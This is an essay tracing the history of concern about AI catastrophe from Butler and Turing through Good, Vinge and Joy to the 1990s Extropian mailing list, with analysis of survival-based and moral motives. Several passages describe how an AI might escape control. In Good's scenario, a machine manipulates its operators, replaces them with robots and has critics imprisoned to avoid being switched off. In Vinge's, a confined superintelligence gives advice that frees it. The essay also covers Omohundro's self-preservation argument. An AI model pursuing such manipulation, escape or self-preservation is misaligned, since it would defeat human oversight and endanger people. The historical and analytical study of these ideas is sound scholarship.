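# Where Concern About AI Catastrophe Came From Before Effective Altruism

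## The question, and the reasons people give for fearing an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence kills all or most people, or permanently takes control from them. Scientists and novelists have described such outcomes since the nineteenth century. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates organised work on the danger to July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Singularity is the moment when technology creates minds smarter than human ones, after which the future becomes hard to predict. The Institute set out to build a superhuman AI that would be good for people, and only later made the danger its main focus.

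Many people now learn about the risk of AI catastrophe through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Effective altruists have put money and careers into preventing such a catastrophe, and some observers trace the whole debate to their ideas. In August 2023 the news agency AFP reported that longtermism had "helped to frame the debate" on AI around human extinction (printed in Taipei Times, 2023). Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

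On the opposite account, people first worried about AI catastrophe because they expected powerful machines within their own lifetimes and wanted to survive them, and the moral case came afterwards. That case is consequentialist, meaning it judges acts only by their outcomes, and in its best-known form extinction matters most because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If this account is right, effective altruists inherited a fear and supplied a justification for it. Some critics go further. Mollie Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind.

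In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, SJ Beard and Emile Torres (2024) divide the study of human extinction into waves. They date the first from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and trace it to two sources, transhumanism and utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by total wellbeing and counts everyone equally. They place effective altruism in the second wave, after 2009. On this chronology, the moral argument predates the movement by about seven years and accompanied transhumanist hopes from the start. Any evidence that reasons based on survival and forecasting came before the moral argument must therefore date from before 2002.

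### Forecasts, motives and justifications

People can agree on a forecast of what machines will do, and perhaps when, but disagree about whether the result would be bad. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes at length a 1970 paper in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined machines taking over while people died out. Good reasoned that if the machines had no consciousness, the utility of their "zombie world" would be zero. He considered this preferable to the many human societies that had kept most people in misery, because their utility was negative.

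Changes of method, too, can leave the reasons for concern unchanged. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a shift in the 2000s from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning with decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. This mostly changed how people predicted the behaviour of a machine with a goal. A writer who made better predictions in 2005 than in 1995 may have had the same reason for concern in both years.

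We also need to separate a person's motive for acting from the justification they give others. Someone might work on AI safety because they fear dying, defend the work by pointing to future generations, and be sincere about both.

### Four reasons to care

People who have written about why an AI catastrophe matters mostly cite their own survival, the welfare of people now alive, an attachment to humanity's continued existence, or the sum of all possible future lives. Many people have more than one reason.

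The simplest reason people give is that they want to survive. The pseudonymous writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist states it in the title *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, Bostrom's term for a threat that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.) In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and writes about his prospects of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him. But the wish to survive can also be a reason to want superintelligence, because somebody who hopes to live for centuries may see it as the only technology likely to arrive in time.

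Another reason is impartial concern for everyone now alive. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, pointed out that AI might soon kill his readers "and everyone they know", and thought that starting with the moral claims of future people made the argument needlessly indirect. Philosophers have a stricter version, the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it brings. The absence of later generations doesn't make it worse, because nobody is there to miss out.

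Attachment to humanity's survival is harder to pin down, and easy to confuse with concern for the sum of future lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler isolates it with a thought experiment in *The Afterlife* (2012). Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler conjectures that few people would be indifferent, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. He also thinks that few would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and oppression, and that most would simply feel dismay. Part of that dismay is for loved ones who would die in the collision. Scheffler thinks another part comes from the nature of valuing, since to value something is nearly always to want it to last. An opponent could reply that people do the weighing too quickly to notice it. Scheffler finds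 this implausible, though a thought experiment can hardly settle the point.

Other philosophers locate the value in humanity itself. Johann Frick holds in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. Robert Adams, quoted in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), described humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty.

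The argument from the sum of future lives differs in counting the people who would never exist as the loss. Derek Parfit gave the classic statement in 1984, comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, since only the war that kills everyone destroys all the rest of history. The idea is older than Parfit and did not depend on effective altruism or AI. Beard and Torres find it in the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, and they report an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasted ten million more years. The New York Review of Books credits both Sagan and the journalist Jonathan Schell with raising the loss of unborn generations as a concern about nuclear weapons.

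Attachment to humanity and the sum of future welfare usually support the same conclusion about extinction, but James Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) describes a case where they can disagree. He starts with a future in which every life is barely not worth living, which he takes to be worse than extinction. The lives are then improved one at a time until all are barely worth living, and he takes this future to be better than extinction. If only welfare counts, the future becomes better than extinction exactly when the good lives outweigh the bad. If humanity has some extra value of its own, that happens earlier, so some futures with more misery than happiness are better than extinction. Fanciullo takes this as a reason to reject the extra value. A defender might accept the result, as people do who keep a family or a nation going through bad times for its own sake. Either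 way, a person can be attached to humanity without ever having calculated the sum.

### Why expected value is not utilitarianism

Multiplying probabilities by stakes is common in the literature on AI risk, but this reasoning need not be utilitarian. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the calculation does not determine those values. Bostrom says in the 2013 paper that judging how serious a risk is requires a standard of evaluation, which could be one particular agent's preferences. An egoist can do the same calculation as a utilitarian, using the value of his or her own life. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a mathematical treatment of when to launch a human-level AI, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

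Not every utilitarian counts future lives, either. Beard and Torres cite the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that a utilitarian wants existing people to be happy but is "neutral about making happy people". In the same 1970 paper, Good argued for discussing ultraintelligent machines early because, however small the chance that they would come soon, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad". He was reasoning about expected value, without saying whose welfare made the repercussions matter.

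For example, suppose six billion people are alive and an action cuts the chance that AI kills them all by 0.1 percentage points.

For an egoist, the action adds 0.1 percentage points to his or her own chance of survival. Someone who counts everyone now alive multiplies one thousandth by six billion and gets six million lives saved in expectation. For someone who values humanity's continued existence, the action makes that 0.1 percentage points more likely, with no obvious way to convert the gain into lives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten trillion people would live later if humanity survived; Sagan's figure is fifty times larger. One thousandth of ten trillion is ten billion, so a person who also counts future lives adds ten billion to the six million, which multiplies the total by more than 1,600. That person would value cutting the risk by six in ten million as highly as someone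 who counts only people now alive values cutting it by one in a thousand.

### Where the reasons agree and where they part

If the action requires little sacrifice, everybody in the example should want it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom lists many ethical outlooks, including democratic and religious ones, that favour reducing existential risk, but he concedes that they may differ substantially over how much priority it deserves.

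That concession matters when money is limited. If the same budget could buy either the 0.1-point cut or medicines certain to save seven million people, an egoist might spend it on their own medical care instead, and anyone who counts only the living should buy the medicines. Anyone who counts the ten trillion should choose the cut, even over a charity that could save all six billion people now alive.

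Real estimates are closer than this. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* bases a calculation on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16 per cent existential risk before 2100. If $10 billion could remove one percentage point of that risk, it would save present lives about twenty times more cheaply than the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would cut the advantage to less than two to one. So AI risk can compete on present lives alone only while the cheap opportunities last, and only if one accepts the guesses about how much risk the money would remove. A commenter in *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* notes that irreversible technological regression would be terrible for people now alive, but so would lots of other things. It becomes a higher priority when one gives weight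 to the long-term future.

The reasons also have different implications for how fast to develop AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, giving a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This limit is high mainly because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

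Waiting may make the launch safer, and when Bostrom accounts for this, the best delay is typically less than ten years. But he notes that his earlier work allowed for very long delays if they lowered existential risk, because it counted future generations. Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day. If superintelligence would end those deaths, and the 0.1-point cut in risk from the example above required a delay, six million present lives would justify waiting about 35 days, while ten billion future lives would justify about 160 years.

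Whether people favor haste or caution does not depend simply on whether their motives are selfish or moral. Häggström takes his own survival into account and still calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, the best policy is never to launch if the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Applying the model still requires a forecast of that risk from another source.

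### Dates, and what counts as evidence of motive

Effective altruism is recent. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, in Oxford in 2009. In 2011 a sister project, 80,000 Hours, began to offer career advice. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, a vote on 5 December that year named the umbrella organisation the Centre for Effective Altruism. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, still leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" for the movement, and in February 2013 he added that people seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

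The phrase itself was older. In January 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" that ranked work towards the Singularity above donations to an AIDS foundation. Yudkowsky used the words "effective altruist" in 2007, and was later surprised to find that he had. People can misremember even the words they used, and they are probably worse at remembering their motives, particularly after years of defending a position in different terms. Later recollections are still useful for things nobody wrote down, such as who talked to whom, and they deserve more trust when they embarrass the person giving them.

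Public justifications are even weaker evidence of motive, since people choose them for an audience. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist admitted choosing that title to drive the point home in an emotionally visceral way. William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, discussed which messages tested well with the educated public, though he also said he got nervous about plans that did not promote what he and his colleagues fundamentally cared about. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows the problem more clearly. He said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He was working out what it implied, so a historian who inferred his motives from the paper would get them wrong.

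The remaining evidence is what people wrote at the time, before they knew which reasons would become respectable. These documents were also written for an audience, and someone posting to a list of fellow enthusiasts may have played up whatever the list admired. The record has gaps, too. The Extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists, opened their mailing list in 1991, but Muehlhauser reported in 2012 that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. He wrote that the public record begins in 1998, but when a reader replied that the archive went back to 1996, he said he had probably got the year wrong.

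## Scientists and writers who warned of thinking machines, 1863 to 2000

Scientists and novelists published warnings about thinking machines for more than a century before the Extropians started their mailing list. Muehlhauser gathered many of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of new arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe that runs up to 1993. He was running the Singularity Institute at the time and filed the old texts under its vocabulary, so his first entry, from 1863, appears under the heading of existential risk. When a reader objected that he had cherry-picked by leaving out the sceptics, he asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. The modern headings are a bigger problem than the missing sceptics, because a short quotation under a later label can hide what the writer feared.

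### Butler and Turing

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines, arguing that people keep and improve the ones that serve them best, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People also keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for humanity, and he predicted that machines would eventually rule.

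Butler did not expect machines to kill anyone. He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would be "probably better off" than in the wild. Machines would treat people kindly because they needed them for repairs and to build new machines. If humanity died out, machines would fare as badly as people, at least until they could reproduce on their own. Butler still demanded that every "well-wisher of his species" destroy every machine at once. In his view, anyone who called this impossible proved that human servitude had already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, including a remark that courtship between steam engines is still some way off, but the joke works only on a reader who minds becoming a well-kept pet. A reader who took the letter literally and cared only about welfare would have no reason to destroy the machines.

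Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up Butler's theme in 1951. He said in a BBC broadcast that May that even if people could keep thinking machines in their place, perhaps by switching them off at well-chosen times, the human species would still "feel greatly humbled". He compared this to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and thought that if machines did overtake us, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years. In another talk from about the same time, he argued that machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. People should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, he said, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

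Scholars disagree about Turing's tone. Some think he was gently mocking people who panic about machines, and others think he was satirizing intellectuals who feared for their status. On either reading, he was less worried than his words suggest. He mentioned the threat to intellectuals' jobs, though he thought they would find plenty to do. The other harms he named were humiliation and loss of control, and he said nothing about deaths.

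### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime British codebreaking centre, where the two talked about intelligent machines, according to the filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had designed to form concepts without step-by-step programming. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), defines learning as a change of procedure, in the light of experience, that tends to improve it. It also defines a second type of learning, in which the learner improves its method of making those changes, and allows for further types above that. Good then pictured a machine able to design a better machine. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand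 over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its best-known form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than any person could, including one better than itself if people had designed it. Its successor would be a better designer still and would repeat the process. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided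 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition.

This reasoning shows that the second machine would be better than the first, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the second machine gains 10 per cent on the first, the third adds another 5 per cent of the first machine's ability, the fourth 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving, but the total gain never passes 20 per cent. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly, and Good gave no evidence about how quickly they would shrink. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably yield an ultraintelligent one. He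 thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Good gave his reason for caring in the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this with the crises of the 1960s, naming the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the fighting in South-East Asia. The dates only partly fit, because Good finished his first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died, and changed it only slightly afterwards. The crises may explain the opening sentence, but they can't explain the idea of an intelligence explosion, for which he cited, among other things, a book review he had published in 1951.

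In 1998, when he was 82, Good linked the sentence to the Cold War in a biographical note written for an award but not read aloud at the ceremony. He now suspected that its word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and he called people lemmings. Because the note corrects his own most famous paper, it deserves more trust than most late recollections.

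### Putting a price on survival

The 1965 paper also includes a short cost-benefit calculation. Good started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant instead. He doubted that anyone would raise more than about a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the benefit would be a billion times the cost, so the project would be worthwhile at any chance of success better than one in a billion, provided the sign was positive.

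Good used a tiny probability and an enormous stake to justify building an ultraintelligent machine. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he applied the same reasoning to its dangers. He expected such a machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the risks. The paper contains his remark about small chances and "enormous" repercussions, and his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

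In the same paper, Good preferred a "zombie world" to miserable human societies. This complicates any history in which forecasts came first and consequentialism arrived decades later, because a leading forecaster was already judging human extinction by its effect on welfare in 1970. Good called the miserable societies negative "while in the condition described", but he did not consider what they might be worth after centuries of improvement. He also did not count the people whom extinction would keep from being born, who account for nearly all of the loss on Parfit's reckoning.

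Good also explained why Turing's remedy of turning off the power would not be enough. As *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him, the machine could begin by recommending its own operators, advising good pay for them and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have others ridicule the remaining critics as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed later. The plan requires no force until the final stage, because people have learned to value the machine's advice, and each step leaves fewer people able to turn it off. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

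The story assumes that people keep taking the advice and that the machine has some reason to stay switched on. Good did not explain the second assumption. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro later gave a reason, which Burden et al. summarise by saying that a system cannot achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, once it no longer exists.

### Moravec's case for hurrying

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought intelligent machines were dangerous but favored developing them quickly. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he wrote that they "threaten our existence", because machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he believed we had very little choice but to build them if our culture was to remain viable. Sooner or later, he argued, a lethal virus would evolve, an asteroid would hit the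 Earth, the sun would expand or invaders would arrive. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture would cope better with such disasters, and the larger ones would come less often, so a culture that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

If a culture faces a constant 1 per cent risk of destruction per century, its chance of lasting a thousand centuries is below one in 20,000, and over a long enough time that chance approaches zero. If growth halves the risk every century, the risks add up to about 2 per cent, so the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of never perishing. Moravec's argument depends on the risk falling in roughly this way. It also depends on the machines removing more danger than they bring, and in the passage he put no number on either.

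He also wrote of the survival of "our culture", whereas Good had written of "the survival of man". A culture can outlive the people who made it if machines carry it on, and the title *Mind Children* presents the machines as offspring. A reader who cares about human beings could therefore accept every step of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

### Vinge on competition and confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined these arguments at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on steady improvement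 in computer hardware, and thought that superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, a network, a very close link between people and computers, or biology.

Vinge's argument rested on speed. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection does, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Minds that could do this even faster would speed up all progress, including the making of still better minds. Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paragraph and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He was more careful than Good about the weak point in the argument. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.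 Hardware progress might then level off because nobody could automate the necessary design work, and the runaway improvement would never start.

Vinge thought that no government could prevent the Singularity once progress toward it had begun. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also did not think that people could safely lock the machine up and examine its results, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked at home with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice"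 that incidentally led to freedom.

The escape works like the plot in Good's story about the switch. The jailers want the prisoner's advice, and they act on it. They could hold the prisoner safely by ignoring everything it produced, but then it would be useless to them. Vinge did not consider a middle course, in which the jailers ask only for answers they can check, such as proofs, and take as long as they like to check them. That might reduce the prisoner's advantage in speed, but it would also lose much of the benefit of its advice, and competitors might be less patient.

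Vinge's prisoner is also the easy case, a mind like ours running fast, which he called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without any human insight, and that a strongly superhuman mind might be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Vinge also thought it would not help to build rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He believed that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine plainly less able, and that competition would favour the versions without them.

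He thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he found it more frightening that superhuman minds might keep minds of human ability as parts of larger systems. Some of the human-level minds might have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. He compared this to how we treat animals.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, also described the best case. People would become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly, and live as long as they could keep the universe going. Even this troubled him, because a mind that stays the same size can't live forever without turning into something like a tape loop, and a mind that keeps growing may lose all fellow-feeling with the person it once was. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical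 frame of good and evil". He feared losing the human idea of a self as well as human dominance. He came close to expressing fear for himself only once, when he said that, for all his optimism, he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

### Joy and the species

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to general readers in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy worried about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because all of them might be able to copy themselves, so one mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He thought small groups with enough knowledge could build them, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations. He expected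 computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030. His remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Butler had demanded something similar as a joke, but Joy was serious. Joy feared for the survival of the species, and he also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human. As a builder of software tools, he felt some responsibility for the result.

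From Butler to Joy, these writers mostly appealed to the fate of the species or to human control over its future. Good and Moravec came nearest to the argument from future lives, because each put a value on survival without any time limit. But neither added up the people who would live in that time, although the idea of doing so had been available since Sidgwick. The warnings also give little support to the idea that the concern began with people who hoped to save their own lives. Turing, for example, allowed a thousand years for the danger to arrive, so he had no personal stake in it.

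### Who had read whom

Some of these writers learned from one another. Turing cited Butler, and Good knew Turing. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's opening sentence with "depends" changed to "may depend". Vinge quoted Good and used Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Burden et al. credit Vinge's essay with popularizing the word "singularity", although the mathematician John von Neumann had used it earlier for the acceleration of technology. The astronomer Martin Rees later placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and likened belief in the Singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. Yudkowsky encountered the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's writing, and much later opened a long paper on the intelligence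 explosion with Good's paragraph of 1965.

The arguments about control were passed on much less consistently. Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had not faced the disturbing consequences, though Good had described human extinction and the failure of the off switch in 1970. Vinge's revised essay cites Good's 1965 paper but not the 1970 one. Apparently no article cited the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012, so most people who later explained why an off switch might fail had probably worked it out for themselves.

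C. Maxwell Cade argued in 1966 that a government which restricted its machine's information would get worse decisions, while one which removed the restrictions would in effect surrender to it. He expected rivals to remove them, which would force everyone else to follow or submit. Vinge reached much the same conclusion about built-in rules in 1993, though there is no evidence that he had read Cade. Von Neumann told an audience in 1949 that, above a certain level of complexity, the process of automata building other automata could become "explosive". Good used the same word in 1958, and may have heard about the lecture or come up with the metaphor independently.

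Some of the arguments may have spread through fiction without leaving citations. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an arms race produces a computer that takes over the planet, and in Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so it can gather strength in secret. Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but reported that he found none. Either the old arguments had reached his circle indirectly, through novels and conversation, or anyone who imagines a much cleverer machine soon has the same worries. The timeline doesn't show which explanation is right, and both are probably true of some ideas.

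Good discussed the utilities of zombie worlds and miserable societies in a paper that hardly anyone cited, so later groups are unlikely to have taken their consequentialism from him. People who joined the discussion in the 1990s could easily find his 1965 paragraph, often without its condition about control, and Vinge's essay, which predicted the Singularity by 2030.

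## Self-interest and survival on the Extropian mailing list, 1991 to 1999

Unlike most of the writers from Butler to Joy, many Extropians had a personal stake in what thinking machines would do. They expected to be alive when superhuman machines arrived and hoped to live for centuries afterwards, so their mailing list arguments about what such machines would do to humanity were also about what would happen to them.

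### What the Extropians wanted

Max More, a British philosophy graduate who moved to Los Angeles, and his friend T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988. "Extropy" was their name for the opposite of entropy, which included intelligence, vitality and growth. The mailing list started in 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), and *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* dates the Extropy Institute to 1992. The group stayed small, and McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper the Observer, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the list.

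In July 1996 More posted the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, to the list (More, 1996). In it he called for an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits on what people could become. He supported research into ageing and looked to cryonics, which means freezing people who die in the hope that later medicine will revive them, and to uploading, which means transferring a mind from the brain into a computer. In politics he wanted free markets and rejected coercion, even for the "good of the whole". His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, Moravec's *Mind Children* and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which derives morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept. Goertzel thought the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government.

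An Extropian could accept all of this without being an egoist, someone who counts only their own interests. More asked for a "cooperative and benevolent attitude" towards people who respected others' rights. But he told McClellan that Extropians should look after the Earth because they planned to live a long time and come back to it: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." He had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science-fiction films, came to the group after a car crash frightened her into signing up to be frozen.

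Anyone who hopes for a very long life has more to lose from an AI catastrophe. If a machine kills everyone, a forty-year-old who expected to die at eighty loses forty years, while one who expected to live to a thousand loses 960. Since advanced AI might also make such long lives possible, Extropians had strong selfish reasons both to want it and to fear it.

The official creed barely covered the fear. Max More told Extropians to dismiss "gloom" and "defeatism", and he mentioned the Singularity only as something some members expected. In 1993, Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The next year he gave the keynote speech at the Extropians' first conference, on how robots would inevitably supersede people. More disagreed with him, saying in 1999 that he had no interest in being superseded and wanted to become something better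 himself.

### The argument begins, September 1998

When More posted the Principles, he mentioned that the list had just moved to a new server and that its posts were now appearing in an archive. Muehlhauser's reader was therefore right that the public record goes back to 1996. For the list's first five years, historians have the magazine, the creed and visiting journalists' reports, but not the members' arguments with one another.

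The archive shows that list members could argue about superintelligence for two weeks without asking whose interests mattered. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to focus the list on Vinge's forecast, and he passed on Vinge's replies. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the programmer Hal Finney took part. According to the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson objected that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress, so fast machine minds might not bring sudden change either. Vinge still thought a very abrupt takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was a future with no Singularity, in which people never learn to manage complex software.

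In another thread that month, a member who signed himself den Otter asked what the Singularity would mean for him. Yudkowsky had written that some generation would eventually face a choice between Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, wanted to weigh the risk of a worldwide disaster during the extra years needed to make humans superintelligent against the risk that an AI built sooner would end "our existence". He thought that people would be able to move into space within a decade or two, and that this favoured waiting. He proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would pool their money and talent and all upload at the same moment. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would accept his own death so long as his "brainchild" lived, and said that even an uploaded copy of himself would not satisfy him.

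### 25 March 1999

The two men returned to the subject six months later, when Yudkowsky was nineteen. He had written that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it". He feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, which he expected before 2015. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself into a superintelligence, so he was in a hurry to build one. He called the altruistic argument for building it a "supplement" to the "basic and very practical" argument that, without some kind of superhuman intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat".

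Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted these lines and denied that everyone would die. He proposed a Mars colony as a refuge for people who saw the trouble coming. He also thought Yudkowsky was afraid of the wrong thing, because nanotechnology and war were dumb tools in the hands of dumb people, whereas facing a superintelligence would be like "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". The list called such beings Powers, a word from Vinge's fiction. Den Otter wrote that "any kind of Power which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he could transcend (become a Power) himself. Den Otter would ignore an objective morality that required him to die.

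Yudkowsky (1999) replied within four hours. He argued that if only one person could ever become a Power, everybody would sabotage everybody else, creating a "snake-pit". He put Den Otter's initial chance of winning at one in six billion, said it could never exceed one in a hundred, and added that nobody would help him build a Mars colony on those terms. He concluded that even a selfish person would do better to create an AI as fast as possible and hope that it was friendly.

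### Den Otter's case, step by step

With the parts that den Otter spelled out later in 1999, his argument runs as follows.

1. A rational person's main aim is to go on living indefinitely, under the best possible conditions.
2. No human can predict or resist a superintelligence.
3. So any superintelligence other than you may kill you, whether it began as a machine or as another person.
4. You have a fair chance of surviving the other dangers, such as war.
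5. If the Singularity comes late enough, you may be able to become a superintelligence yourself.
6. Therefore you should delay it until you can.

The argument depends on comparing odds, because a terrible threat can still be the best option available. In July, during a long debate over whether to build AI or enhance humans first, Yudkowsky gave den Otter a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload, which he called extremely optimistic, and AI a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, which he called extremely pessimistic. On those figures, AI offered ten times better odds. Den Otter objected that nobody would step into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten, but doing so would make sense if staying outside were even deadlier. His better objection was that six was an arbitrary number. Thousands could upload together, and he thought those involved might then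 have up to a 50 per cent chance.

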